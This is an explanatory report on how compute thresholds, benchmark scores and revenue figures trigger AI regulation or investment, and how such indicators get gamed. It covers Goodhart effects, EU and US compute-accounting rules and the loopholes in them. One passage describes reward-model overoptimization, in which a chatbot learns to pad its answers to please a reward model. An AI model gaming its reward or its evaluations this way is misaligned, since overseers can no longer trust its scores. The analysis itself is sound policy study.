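# AI Indicators That Become Targets: What Happens When Thresholds, Benchmarks and Revenue Figures Trigger Regulation or Investment

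## What changes when something depends on an AI indicator?

An AI indicator is a measurable quantity from which people infer something harder to observe about an AI model or the company behind it, such as how capable the model is, how much harm it could do, or how much the company will earn. The best-known indicators are the amount of computation used to train a model, the model's score on a standard test, and the company's revenue and number of users. An indicator has little effect on the companies it describes until a law or an investment depends on it. Those companies then have a reason to change the number, and they can often do so without changing what it was supposed to indicate.

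Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. People write the totals for large models as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred programming problems, with a scoring rule for comparing models. A trigger is a rule or practice that leads to a legal duty, a payment or an investment when an indicator reaches a certain value, called the threshold.

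### Why governments and investors use proxies

A model's capability has to be inferred from tests. These cost money, their results depend on how hard the tester tries, and they come late, because a developer has to build most of a model before anyone can test it. Developers plan training compute in advance, which lets lawmakers regulate earlier. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, before there is a finished model to examine. Compute also correlates with capability, at least roughly and among models of the same period. Because compute is a number, officials don't have to argue about what "dangerous" means in each case.

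Several of these laws also use revenue, but for a different purpose. A company's revenue indicates its size, and so whether it can afford to comply, but not how dangerous its model is.

Investors also rely on indicators, because they must value companies today whose profits, if any, lie years ahead. They look at the benchmark results a developer publishes with a new model, the model's rank on public leaderboards, the company's revenue (often one recent month's figure multiplied by twelve), and its number of users. A contract may release money when revenue reaches a stated figure, but more often investors decide by comparing a company's numbers with a rival's. Companies want these numbers to be high, unlike the numbers that trigger legal duties, which a company may prefer to keep low.

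### The legal triggers

Four laws impose duties based on the compute used to train a model. As of December 2026, the European Union's and California's are in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk; extra duties to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
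| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; for "large" developers, also revenue above $500 million a year | Report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, also a published safety framework and risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file an ownership statement | Starts 1 January 2027 |
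| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York; large developers also need a yearly outside audit | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The European Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers cover every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so a developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP avoids only the extra duties.

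California and New York use compute to determine whether a company is a frontier developer, then revenue to determine whether it is a large one. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that much depends on the revenue threshold. A company above 10^26 operations but below $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. But the safety framework requirement applies only to large developers, as do the civil penalties that the two attorneys general can seek for breaches of these duties.

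New York's legislature first defined large developers by compute. An amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's briefing *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Its legislature kept the thresholds and added an audit that neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

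Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites analysts who expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, a threshold that covers only the few largest models today will cover many more by 2030, even if developers ignore it.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

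The idea that numbers become less reliable when people use them to guide decisions is much older than these laws. It is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, though the wording most people now use is not his. In 1975, he wrote about monetary policy in the United Kingdom that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." He meant the kind of relation that a central bank estimates from past data, such as the one between the money supply and interest rates, and then tries to use as a policy tool.

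Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a broader claim at about the same time. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that the indicator would also distort the process it was meant to monitor. School tests were one of his examples. When scores become the goal of teaching, they stop being a good sign of what pupils know, and the teaching gets worse too. Versions of his law go back to 1969, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he arguably came before Goodhart.

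The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar sentence the year before and attached Goodhart's name to it.

Strathern's version is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more exact in a way that matters for AI. Goodhart described a relation between two things, such as a developer's count of its training operations and the model's capability. The count can be accurate even when it is no longer a reliable guide to capability. Strathern's phrase "ceases to be a good measure" makes it sound as if the count itself were wrong. Goodhart also wrote "will tend to", which allows that some indicators may remain reliable.

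Indicators can also drift for reasons other than a rule. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, and would do so even without AI laws. Strictly speaking, a Goodhart effect is only the part of the drift that happens because people act on the indicator. Separating that part from the rest takes evidence, and a motive for gaming a number is not evidence that anyone has gamed it.

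### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by mechanism. They use "regulator" to mean anyone who makes decisions based on a number. The regulator they imagine cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts whatever scores above some cutoff.

The mildest problem comes from noise. If M is G plus a random error, then whatever clears a high cutoff is probably both better and luckier than average. A company that tests forty versions of a model and releases the top scorer gets a good version whose score is somewhat too high, so the model will usually do a little worse on new questions. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and say that no inexact metric can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, says it seems to be the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because someone who knows the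 size of the noise can lower the scores to correct for it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes this same model of goal plus error and finds that the harm depends on how the errors are distributed. The effect is very weak when errors are normally distributed, but it can become strong when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are far more common. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M, so a higher score among the leaders points to a worse AI model.

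In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is stronger than the instrument can withstand. The same can happen with an AI benchmark in which a few of the official answers are wrong. Between 40% and 70%, a higher score means more correct answers. Close to 100%, the only points left are on the faulty questions, and a model can gain them only by giving the wrong answer listed in the key. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

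Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a metric, or something that affects the metric, without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbot training. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well with it. Suppose good answers tend to be long because informative answers take more words. The reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the chatbot then learns to write longer answers that are no better, even though nobody is trying to cheat.

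Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. A developer whose next funding round depends on a benchmark score could put the test questions into the model's training data, and the score would go up while the capability stayed put. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this group, together with the story of the British officials in colonial India who supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, whereupon people started breeding cobras. (They are careful to write "supposed".)

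Most of the worry about legal thresholds and funding rounds concerns the adversarial kind. But the four kinds often occur together, and the first three can open a gap between score and capability even when everyone behaves honestly, so a gap on its own is weak evidence of gaming.

### A simple model of a gamed score

How much information does a number lose when people game it? Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, supply a model that gives an answer. The people or firms in it differ in two respects. One is their natural action, meaning what they would do if nothing hung on being observed. The other is their gaming ability, meaning how cheaply they can push the observed number up. For an AI benchmark this comes to

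score = capability + gaming

where capability is the score that the model would earn if its developer made no special effort to raise it.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), a companion paper by the same two economists, derives the gaming term from a cost calculation. Suppose each extra point of score is worth β to the developer, and inflating the score by b points costs b²/(2mγ), where γ is the developer's gaming ability and m is how easy the test is to manipulate. The developer keeps inflating until one more point costs as much as it brings in, which happens at b = mβγ. When β is zero, developers don't inflate their scores, so the score equals capability. Doubling the stakes, β, doubles every developer's inflation.

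Now suppose that gaming varies across developers independently of capability. The two variances then add up, and the share of the variation in scores that reflects capability is

var(capability) / (var(capability) + var(gaming))

The table works out three cases for a group of models whose capability has a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100. The third column gives the best estimate of how far a model's capability is above average when its score is 20 points above average. The fourth gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly picked models is the more capable, assuming that capability and scores both follow a normal distribution.

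| Spread of gaming | Share of score variance that reflects capability | Estimated capability lead of a model scoring 20 points above average | Chance that the higher scorer is more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100% | 20 points | 100% |
| 5 points | 80% | 16 points | 85% |
| 10 points | 50% | 10 points | 75% |

Because the spreads are squared, a small amount of gaming does little damage. The share is still 96% at a spread of 2 points, but it falls quickly beyond that. Inflation is proportional to β, so doubling the stakes is enough to move from the second row to the third.

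The formula does not include the average amount of gaming. If three models have capabilities of 60, 70 and 80 and every developer adds 8 points, the scores are 68, 78 and 88, which are all too high but in the right order. If the first developer adds 15 points, the second adds 2 and the third adds nothing, the scores are 75, 72 and 80, and the weakest model ranks above the middle one. Equal gaming does not mislead an investor who only wants to know which model leads. It matters more for a trigger with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 75, equal gaming of 8 points puts the middle model above it, although that model's capability is 70. Anyone who measures progress by the rise in scores over the years will also mistake a general increase in gaming for better models.

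Frankel and Kartik also conclude that when more observers see the same behaviour, those already watching can learn less from it. A benchmark may become less informative to researchers once investors begin to consult it, because developers then have more at stake in their scores.

All of this assumes that gaming and capability are unrelated, but they may well be related. The best-funded developers might be good at both. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, with both spreads at 10 points, the score accounts for 75% of the variation in capability, compared with 50% if they are unrelated. If weaker developers tend to game more, and the correlation is minus 0.5, the figure drops to 25%.

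There is also some evidence from school exams that raising the stakes does not always make an indicator less informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper, uses a natural experiment in Brazil in which similar students took the same standardized test, either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students widened when the stakes were high, as expected if wealthier families pay for test preparation. But the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did at college. One possible reason is that the qualities that get a student through months of preparation also help at university.

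Frankel and Kartik deliberately leave this possibility out. In their companion paper, they assume that the effort put into raising the score produces nothing else of value. That will be true of only some of the methods AI developers use. A company that trains its model on thousands of new programming problems, because buyers look at a coding benchmark, probably ends up with a better programmer as well as a higher score. Training on the benchmark's own answers raises the score but achieves little else.

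## What counts as training compute?

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but a model's figure depends on which operations the developer includes and how it estimates them. The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) gives three examples: pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first run, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Synthetic data is training material produced by an AI model. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training that adapts the model, for instance to answering questions.

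An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives more detail on what counts as training compute. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that a developer should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

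That rule is for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. For this threshold, a developer counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so one model can have two correct compute figures under the same guidelines.

### Estimating the total

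Developers may choose their own method, and the annex describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's peak operations per second, and U the average share of that peak achieved. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 25 days, or 2.16 million seconds. Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and utilisation averages 40%. Training compute is then about 8.5×10^24 FLOP. If utilisation was really 50%, the total is 1.07×10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold.

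Utilisation in language-model training usually lies between 20% and 60%, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The peak figure needs care too. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who looks up the wrong peak will be out by a factor of two. (The annex gives every operation the same weight, whatever its precision.)

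The architecture-based method needs no information about the chips. For a large language model of the usual kind, it comes to

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 has a simple origin. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

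This short formula assumes a dense model, in which every parameter helps process every token. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, and Erben and colleagues advise counting just the active ones. The formula also ignores some extra computation that long texts require, though this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25.

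The two methods agree less well with each other. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models whose developers had published enough information, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They cite earlier work that found gaps of up to about a factor of two. They recommended requiring developers to report both estimates and applying the threshold to the geometric mean. The Commission asks for only one estimate, so a developer whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of 10^25 has some room to choose which to report.

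### What goes into the count

Training compute includes pre-training and any later training of the model by the same developer. Later training used to take relatively little computation. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B on example answers took about 1% as much computation as pre-training it. For DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step, they estimate that about 20% of the total computation came after pre-training. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts and to keep monitoring it for as long as the model is in use, because later training can push the total over the threshold.

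If a developer merges the weights (the trained parameters) of several models, or starts from the weights of an existing one, the computation used to produce those weights also counts. So does the computation used to generate synthetic data, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

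The annex also lists computation that a developer may leave out.

| Left out of the count | Reason in the annex |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | They diagnose the model without making it more capable |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards | They improve capability only through what people learn from them |
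| Training the parent model used in distillation | None stated |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | None stated |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | None beyond the saving of memory |

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. If a developer generates a batch of 100 samples and trains on ten, the compute used to generate the other ninety counts, but if it rejects the whole batch, none of that compute counts. A developer with a lot of rejected data could probably describe much of it as either case.

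Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, has caused confusion. The law firm DLA Piper writes that distilled and quantized versions of a model must take into account the FLOP used to create the original. But the annex explicitly provides that a distilled model's total need not include the computation used to train its parent. DLA Piper's reading works better for quantized copies, which inherit the parent's weights and store them with less precision. The main text of the guidelines may explain the mistake. It mentions distillation among the techniques by which a provider may develop a model, and then treats everything the provider does after the large pre-training run as part of one model's life. A company that distils its own large model might therefore have to argue that the small one is a separate model.

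The exclusion covers training the parent. The parent's outputs are synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them counts if the data is private. Suppose a parent trained with 5×10^25 FLOP uses 5×10^23 FLOP to generate private training data, and a smaller model uses 2×10^24 FLOP to learn from it. Under the annex, the smaller model's total is 2.5×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. Including the parent's training would raise the total to 5.25×10^25 FLOP, 21 times as much.

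Erben and colleagues justify leaving out parent and auxiliary models on the grounds that nobody can say what share of a parent model's training ended up in the data it produced, and that the training compute of models available only through a paid service is often secret. They would go further than the annex and exclude all generation of reusable synthetic data, whether or not the data is private. They compare it to assembling any other dataset, because the data remains useful for training other models. They acknowledge that the Act's recital names synthetic data generation as something that counts.

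Erben and colleagues make an exception for data that is useful only to the model in training. Their case study is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so leaving out the search would remove more than 99% of the total. They count the search because the positions were tailored to the program's current level of play. Developers now use related methods with language models, so this exception is likely to matter more.

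The two texts also differ on some models built from existing ones. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. The annex counts the computation behind all the weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default use only the largest of the ten figures, 10^25 FLOP, because such a model may mostly reuse abilities that its parts already have. They concede that a developer could exploit this by hiding computation in many slightly smaller components. When a developer instead merges several models into a single set of weights, Erben and colleagues would add up the computation much as the annex does, counting any shared base model once.

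### One model, several figures

An invented example shows how these choices add up. A developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, then trains it further, partly on synthetic data that it generated itself.

| Activity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training: 6 × 200 billion × 7 trillion | 8.4×10^24 |
| Further training | 1.0×10^24 |
| Generating the synthetic data | 1.5×10^24 |
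| Total if the synthetic data is private | 1.09×10^25 |
| Total if the synthetic data is public | 9.4×10^24 |

The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk if its data is private, because its training compute is then above 10^25 FLOP. With public data the figure is below that threshold, even though the model's weights and behaviour could be identical. The annex's wording even seems to let the developer get below the threshold by publishing the dataset, although that would also give competitors the data.

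The estimate itself may also be inaccurate. The Commission accepts any figure that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A developer that reports 9.4×10^24 may therefore have used up to about 1.22×10^25. If the reported figure is between 7.7×10^24 and 10^25, an official can't tell from it alone whether the model is above the threshold. The Commission allows this margin because developers often have to make the estimate before training has finished. Developers may not subtract 30% from a figure they believe, and they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

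### When another company modifies the model

The total can also depend on who does the training. If the original developer trains its model further, the new computation counts toward the model's total. Under the guidelines, an outside company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version, with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission says that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold.

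Suppose the invented model used public synthetic data and has a total of 9.4×10^24 FLOP. If its developer trains it with another 2×10^24, the total rises to 1.14×10^25, which is over the threshold. If an unrelated company does the same training instead, it uses only 21% of the original compute, so it does not become a provider under the one-third rule, and the original developer's total stays at 9.4×10^24. Neither company would then seem to owe the extra duties, even though the resulting model is the same. The Commission could still step in, because it can designate a model as a systemic risk under the Act whatever its compute, and it treats the one-third rule as indicative, with room for case-by-case assessment.

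A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute was used to train the original, or be able to estimate it. In that case, it becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the relevant legal threshold. That limit is about 3.3×10^24 for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and 3.3×10^22 for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23). The invented model, at 9.4×10^24, is in the second group. A company that knows this figure can use about 3.1×10^24 to modify the model before becoming a provider, while one with no figure or estimate can use only about a hundredth of that. Anyone building on a model just below the systemic-risk threshold therefore has a strong reason to ask for the original figure.

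California's legislature had tried a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. Its bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. That is 30% of the training compute of a model at the bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third, and a smaller share for larger models.

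### The American wording

California's current law, SB 53, has no equivalent of the Commission's annex. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law's threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts.) This leaves open whether generating synthetic data counts, and a lawyer could defend including it or leaving it out. If the invented model were ten times larger, its training would come to 9.4×10^25 operations, below California's threshold, but including the generation of its private synthetic data would bring the total to 1.09×10^26, above it.

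California's definition covers both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Almost all large-scale training uses floating-point arithmetic today, but Erben and colleagues describe an experimental design called BitNet that replaces most of the multiplications with much simpler binary operations. It is unclear how a threshold in FLOP would apply to such a model.

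New York's law originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert published by JD Supra. That clause would have covered the small model in the distillation example if its parent had been large enough and its own training expensive enough. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that replaced this definition with one that follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A distilled model now has to reach 10^26 operations on its own count.

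Either state could still make the rule more precise. Gluck notes that New York's law lets its regulator write detailed rules, while California's Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature would have to pass any change.

The first American threshold of this kind was set by a federal order, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations. It also applied to computing clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical peak, would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Giving the government information about clusters as well as models made undeclared training runs harder to hide. The order was revoked in January 2025, and neither California's law nor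 New York's has a similar provision for clusters.

### Accounting principles that are harder to game

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that a developer count everything it spends on a project, including abandoned versions and the training of parent models, which the Commission's annex leaves out. The paper criticises the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for guidelines that omit abandoned versions, because developers could use such gaps to keep much of their work out of the count. Its example of a misleadingly low figure is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That sum left out DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned by distillation.

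Casper and colleagues would allow two exemptions. The first is for models and datasets that others have released for free, partly because their history is often impossible to trace. Regulators could still count anything the same developer had released within, say, the previous six months, to prevent it from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource. This rule would also cover the synthetic dataset in the invented example. The second exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a compute threshold does not discourage safety work. Erben and colleagues advise against this exemption because safety training often makes a model more capable as well. Casper and colleagues accept that the two are hard to separate and would require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that others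 can audit.

Under the rest of their principles, developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to itemise them. Regulators would update the rules regularly and set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and crossing either would trigger the duties. A developer can lower its compute by paying people to write training data, or lower its costs by having a model generate the data, but it is harder to lower both at once.

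Counting everything makes the figure harder to manipulate, but part of the total then reflects how many attempts the developer needed, which may have little to do with what the model can do. Suppose the developer of the invented model also used 2×10^24 FLOP on versions it abandoned. Casper and colleagues would put the total at 1.29×10^25, while a competitor that got the same model right at the first attempt would report 1.09×10^25. Research that a company uses for several models is even harder to assign to one of them, and Casper and colleagues admit that some grey areas will remain.

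### Nobody independently checks the figure

All of these rules depend on developers applying them honestly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States under the former executive order, and found that all relied on figures reported by developers themselves. None had an independent technical way to verify these figures or to confirm that a developer had disclosed all its large training runs. California and New York require even less, since the duties Gluck lists for the two states do not include reporting a compute figure.

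In the EU, a developer whose model will exceed 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, state the amount to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. A developer whose own estimate is below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, but it normally has to record its training compute in technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that wrongly estimates an open-source model to be below the threshold may therefore neither notify the Commission nor document the model's training compute.

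Officials could ask for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate and compare them. Erben and colleagues think this is feasible under the Act's existing powers, but they would treat a gap as evidence of a breach only if it were implausibly large, more than about a factor of ten. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the developer supplies the inputs to both. The comparison could expose a gross lie, but it would not catch the developer of the invented model if it reported 9.4×10^24 instead of 1.09×10^25, a difference of 14%.

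Cloud companies have better evidence because their billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. However, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, a developer can split its work between several providers, and some developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider. The records also don't separate the operations that legally count from those that don't, so an inspector would still have to learn from the developer whether a month of chip time went into a failed experiment or into private training data.

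Meters built into chips could eventually count operations directly. Ansari says they need more research and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years before enough chips had them.

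## Why does a regulated input lose its link to capability?

Even a perfect meter in every chip would only count operations. To judge a model's capability from that count, officials need a relation between operations and capability estimated from earlier models. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained why such relations can fail once a government bases a policy on them. Economists call his argument the Lucas critique.

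Governments at the time tested policies on large statistical models of the economy. Economists estimated from past data how households and firms responded to income, prices and taxes, then changed a policy in the model to predict its effects. Lucas objected that people had chosen these responses based on the policies they expected. Under a different policy they would respond differently, so the estimates would change. A model could therefore forecast the next few months accurately and still be useless for comparing policies.

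One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms that expect a credit to end soon will hurry to buy while it lasts, but a leading study had assumed that firms took every credit to be permanent. Lucas imagined a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. He calculated that its arrival would make firms want about 4.5 times as much additional equipment as a permanent credit of the same size would, though he thought that treating delays more realistically would lower the figure somewhat.

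Goodhart observed that statistical regularities collapse when policymakers use them for control. Lucas gave a reason: the regularities consist partly of people's choices. He also noted in a footnote that some relations drift because technology changes, whatever the government does. Both kinds of drift affect compute thresholds.

### The choice inside a compute threshold

Researchers often summarise a training run by its effective compute, E·C. As the research institute Epoch AI explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), C is the number of operations the developer performs, and E is the efficiency of its data and algorithms compared with some older method. If the data and algorithms are four times as efficient, 10^25 FLOP achieves what used to take 4×10^25.

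Capability tends to rise by a similar step each time effective compute goes up tenfold. A simple version of the relation is therefore

capability = a + b · log10(E·C) = [a + b · log10(E)] + b · log10(C)

where a and b are constants estimated from past models. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI, gives an idea of the size of b. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP.

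Suppose a regulator fits this line to past models and sets a threshold at the compute where capability begins to be worrying. The regulator can see C but not E. This does little harm as long as E grows at its usual pace, because the part in square brackets then rises steadily and the regulator can lower the threshold on a schedule. But E depends partly on how developers divide their spending between better data and methods and more computation. The developers in the regulator's sample made that choice before the threshold existed, when an extra operation cost them only the chip time.

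A hypothetical developer wants to train a model that would take 2×10^25 FLOP with its current methods. It could instead pay for research that doubles its efficiency, and then train the model with 10^25 FLOP. Computation costs $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, and complying with the legal duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP costs $5 million.

| | Current methods, 2×10^25 FLOP | Doubled efficiency, 10^25 FLOP |
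|---|---|---|
| Computation | $20 million | $10 million |
| Research | none | $12 million |
| Total without the rule | $20 million | $22 million |
| Legal duties | $5 million | none |
| Total with the rule | $25 million | $22 million |

The rule leads the developer to pay for the research and stay at the threshold instead of using its current methods. The model is equally capable either way, but the regulator's line would now underestimate its GPQA Diamond score by 3.6 points. The developer could get a similar result by moving work to a stage the law does not count. This could be worthwhile even if it saved no computation, provided the extra cost is less than $5 million.

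If the research cost $8 million instead of $12 million, the developer would do it even without the rule, because $18 million is less than $20 million. The regulator would see the same model with the same count in both cases.

### How far the substitution can go

Writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind examined these substitutions in a joint 2025 essay. They write that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and that more pre-training fairly reliably produced a better model. They see three problems with relying on total training compute now.

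One reason is that the total gives every operation the same weight, although some operations add far more capability than others. Their main example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, while o1-high, which had this training, scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. They estimate that the additional training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. (It is not certain that o1 started from GPT-4o, but Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, also report that it did.) Some of the gain came from o1-high's longer computation on each question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

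Developers also use compute that the usual total leaves out. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capability of its larger parent model with 3% of the parent's training compute. The EU's count excludes the training of both parent models and reward models. Experiments are another large omission. Final training runs make up only a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026).

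Third, a model can become more capable after training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes a model much better at programming by giving it access to tools and databases, without adding to its training compute. A deployed model can also do more computation on each request. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats inference, the running of a finished model, as a separate sector with its own efficiency and compute.

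Any conversion of these gains into training compute is very rough. At Denain's 12 points per tenfold increase, the 29-point difference between GPT-4o and o1-high would correspond to more than 200 times as much compute. But Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times as much compute, on GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks. Denain's trend is probably the less reliable guide here because it left out o1 and many other leading models, for which Epoch had no compute estimates.

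All of these scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and reasoning training has since come to use much more compute. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed using more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than had been used to pre-train the base model. The EU counts post-training compute, so some of the substitution that seemed to require almost no extra compute in 2025 now adds to the counted total.

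### Correcting the count

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) make the fullest attempt to quantify these substitutions. They also propose a correction for each.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A detectable general improvement once it exceeds about 15% of the original training compute | Count fine-tuning above 15% |
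| Reusing an existing model, for instance by distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Divide the threshold by 10, or cover every model whose parent is above the threshold |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | 20–76% less training compute | Lower the EU threshold for such models to 5×10^24 FLOP, or 2×10^24 to be cautious |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request | About 100 times less training compute | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

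The 15% comes from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and training data. Pistillo and Villalobos take a 2% fall in error as the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation, which requires 14.4% more compute under the scaling law. They wrote this correction mainly for the American executive order, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

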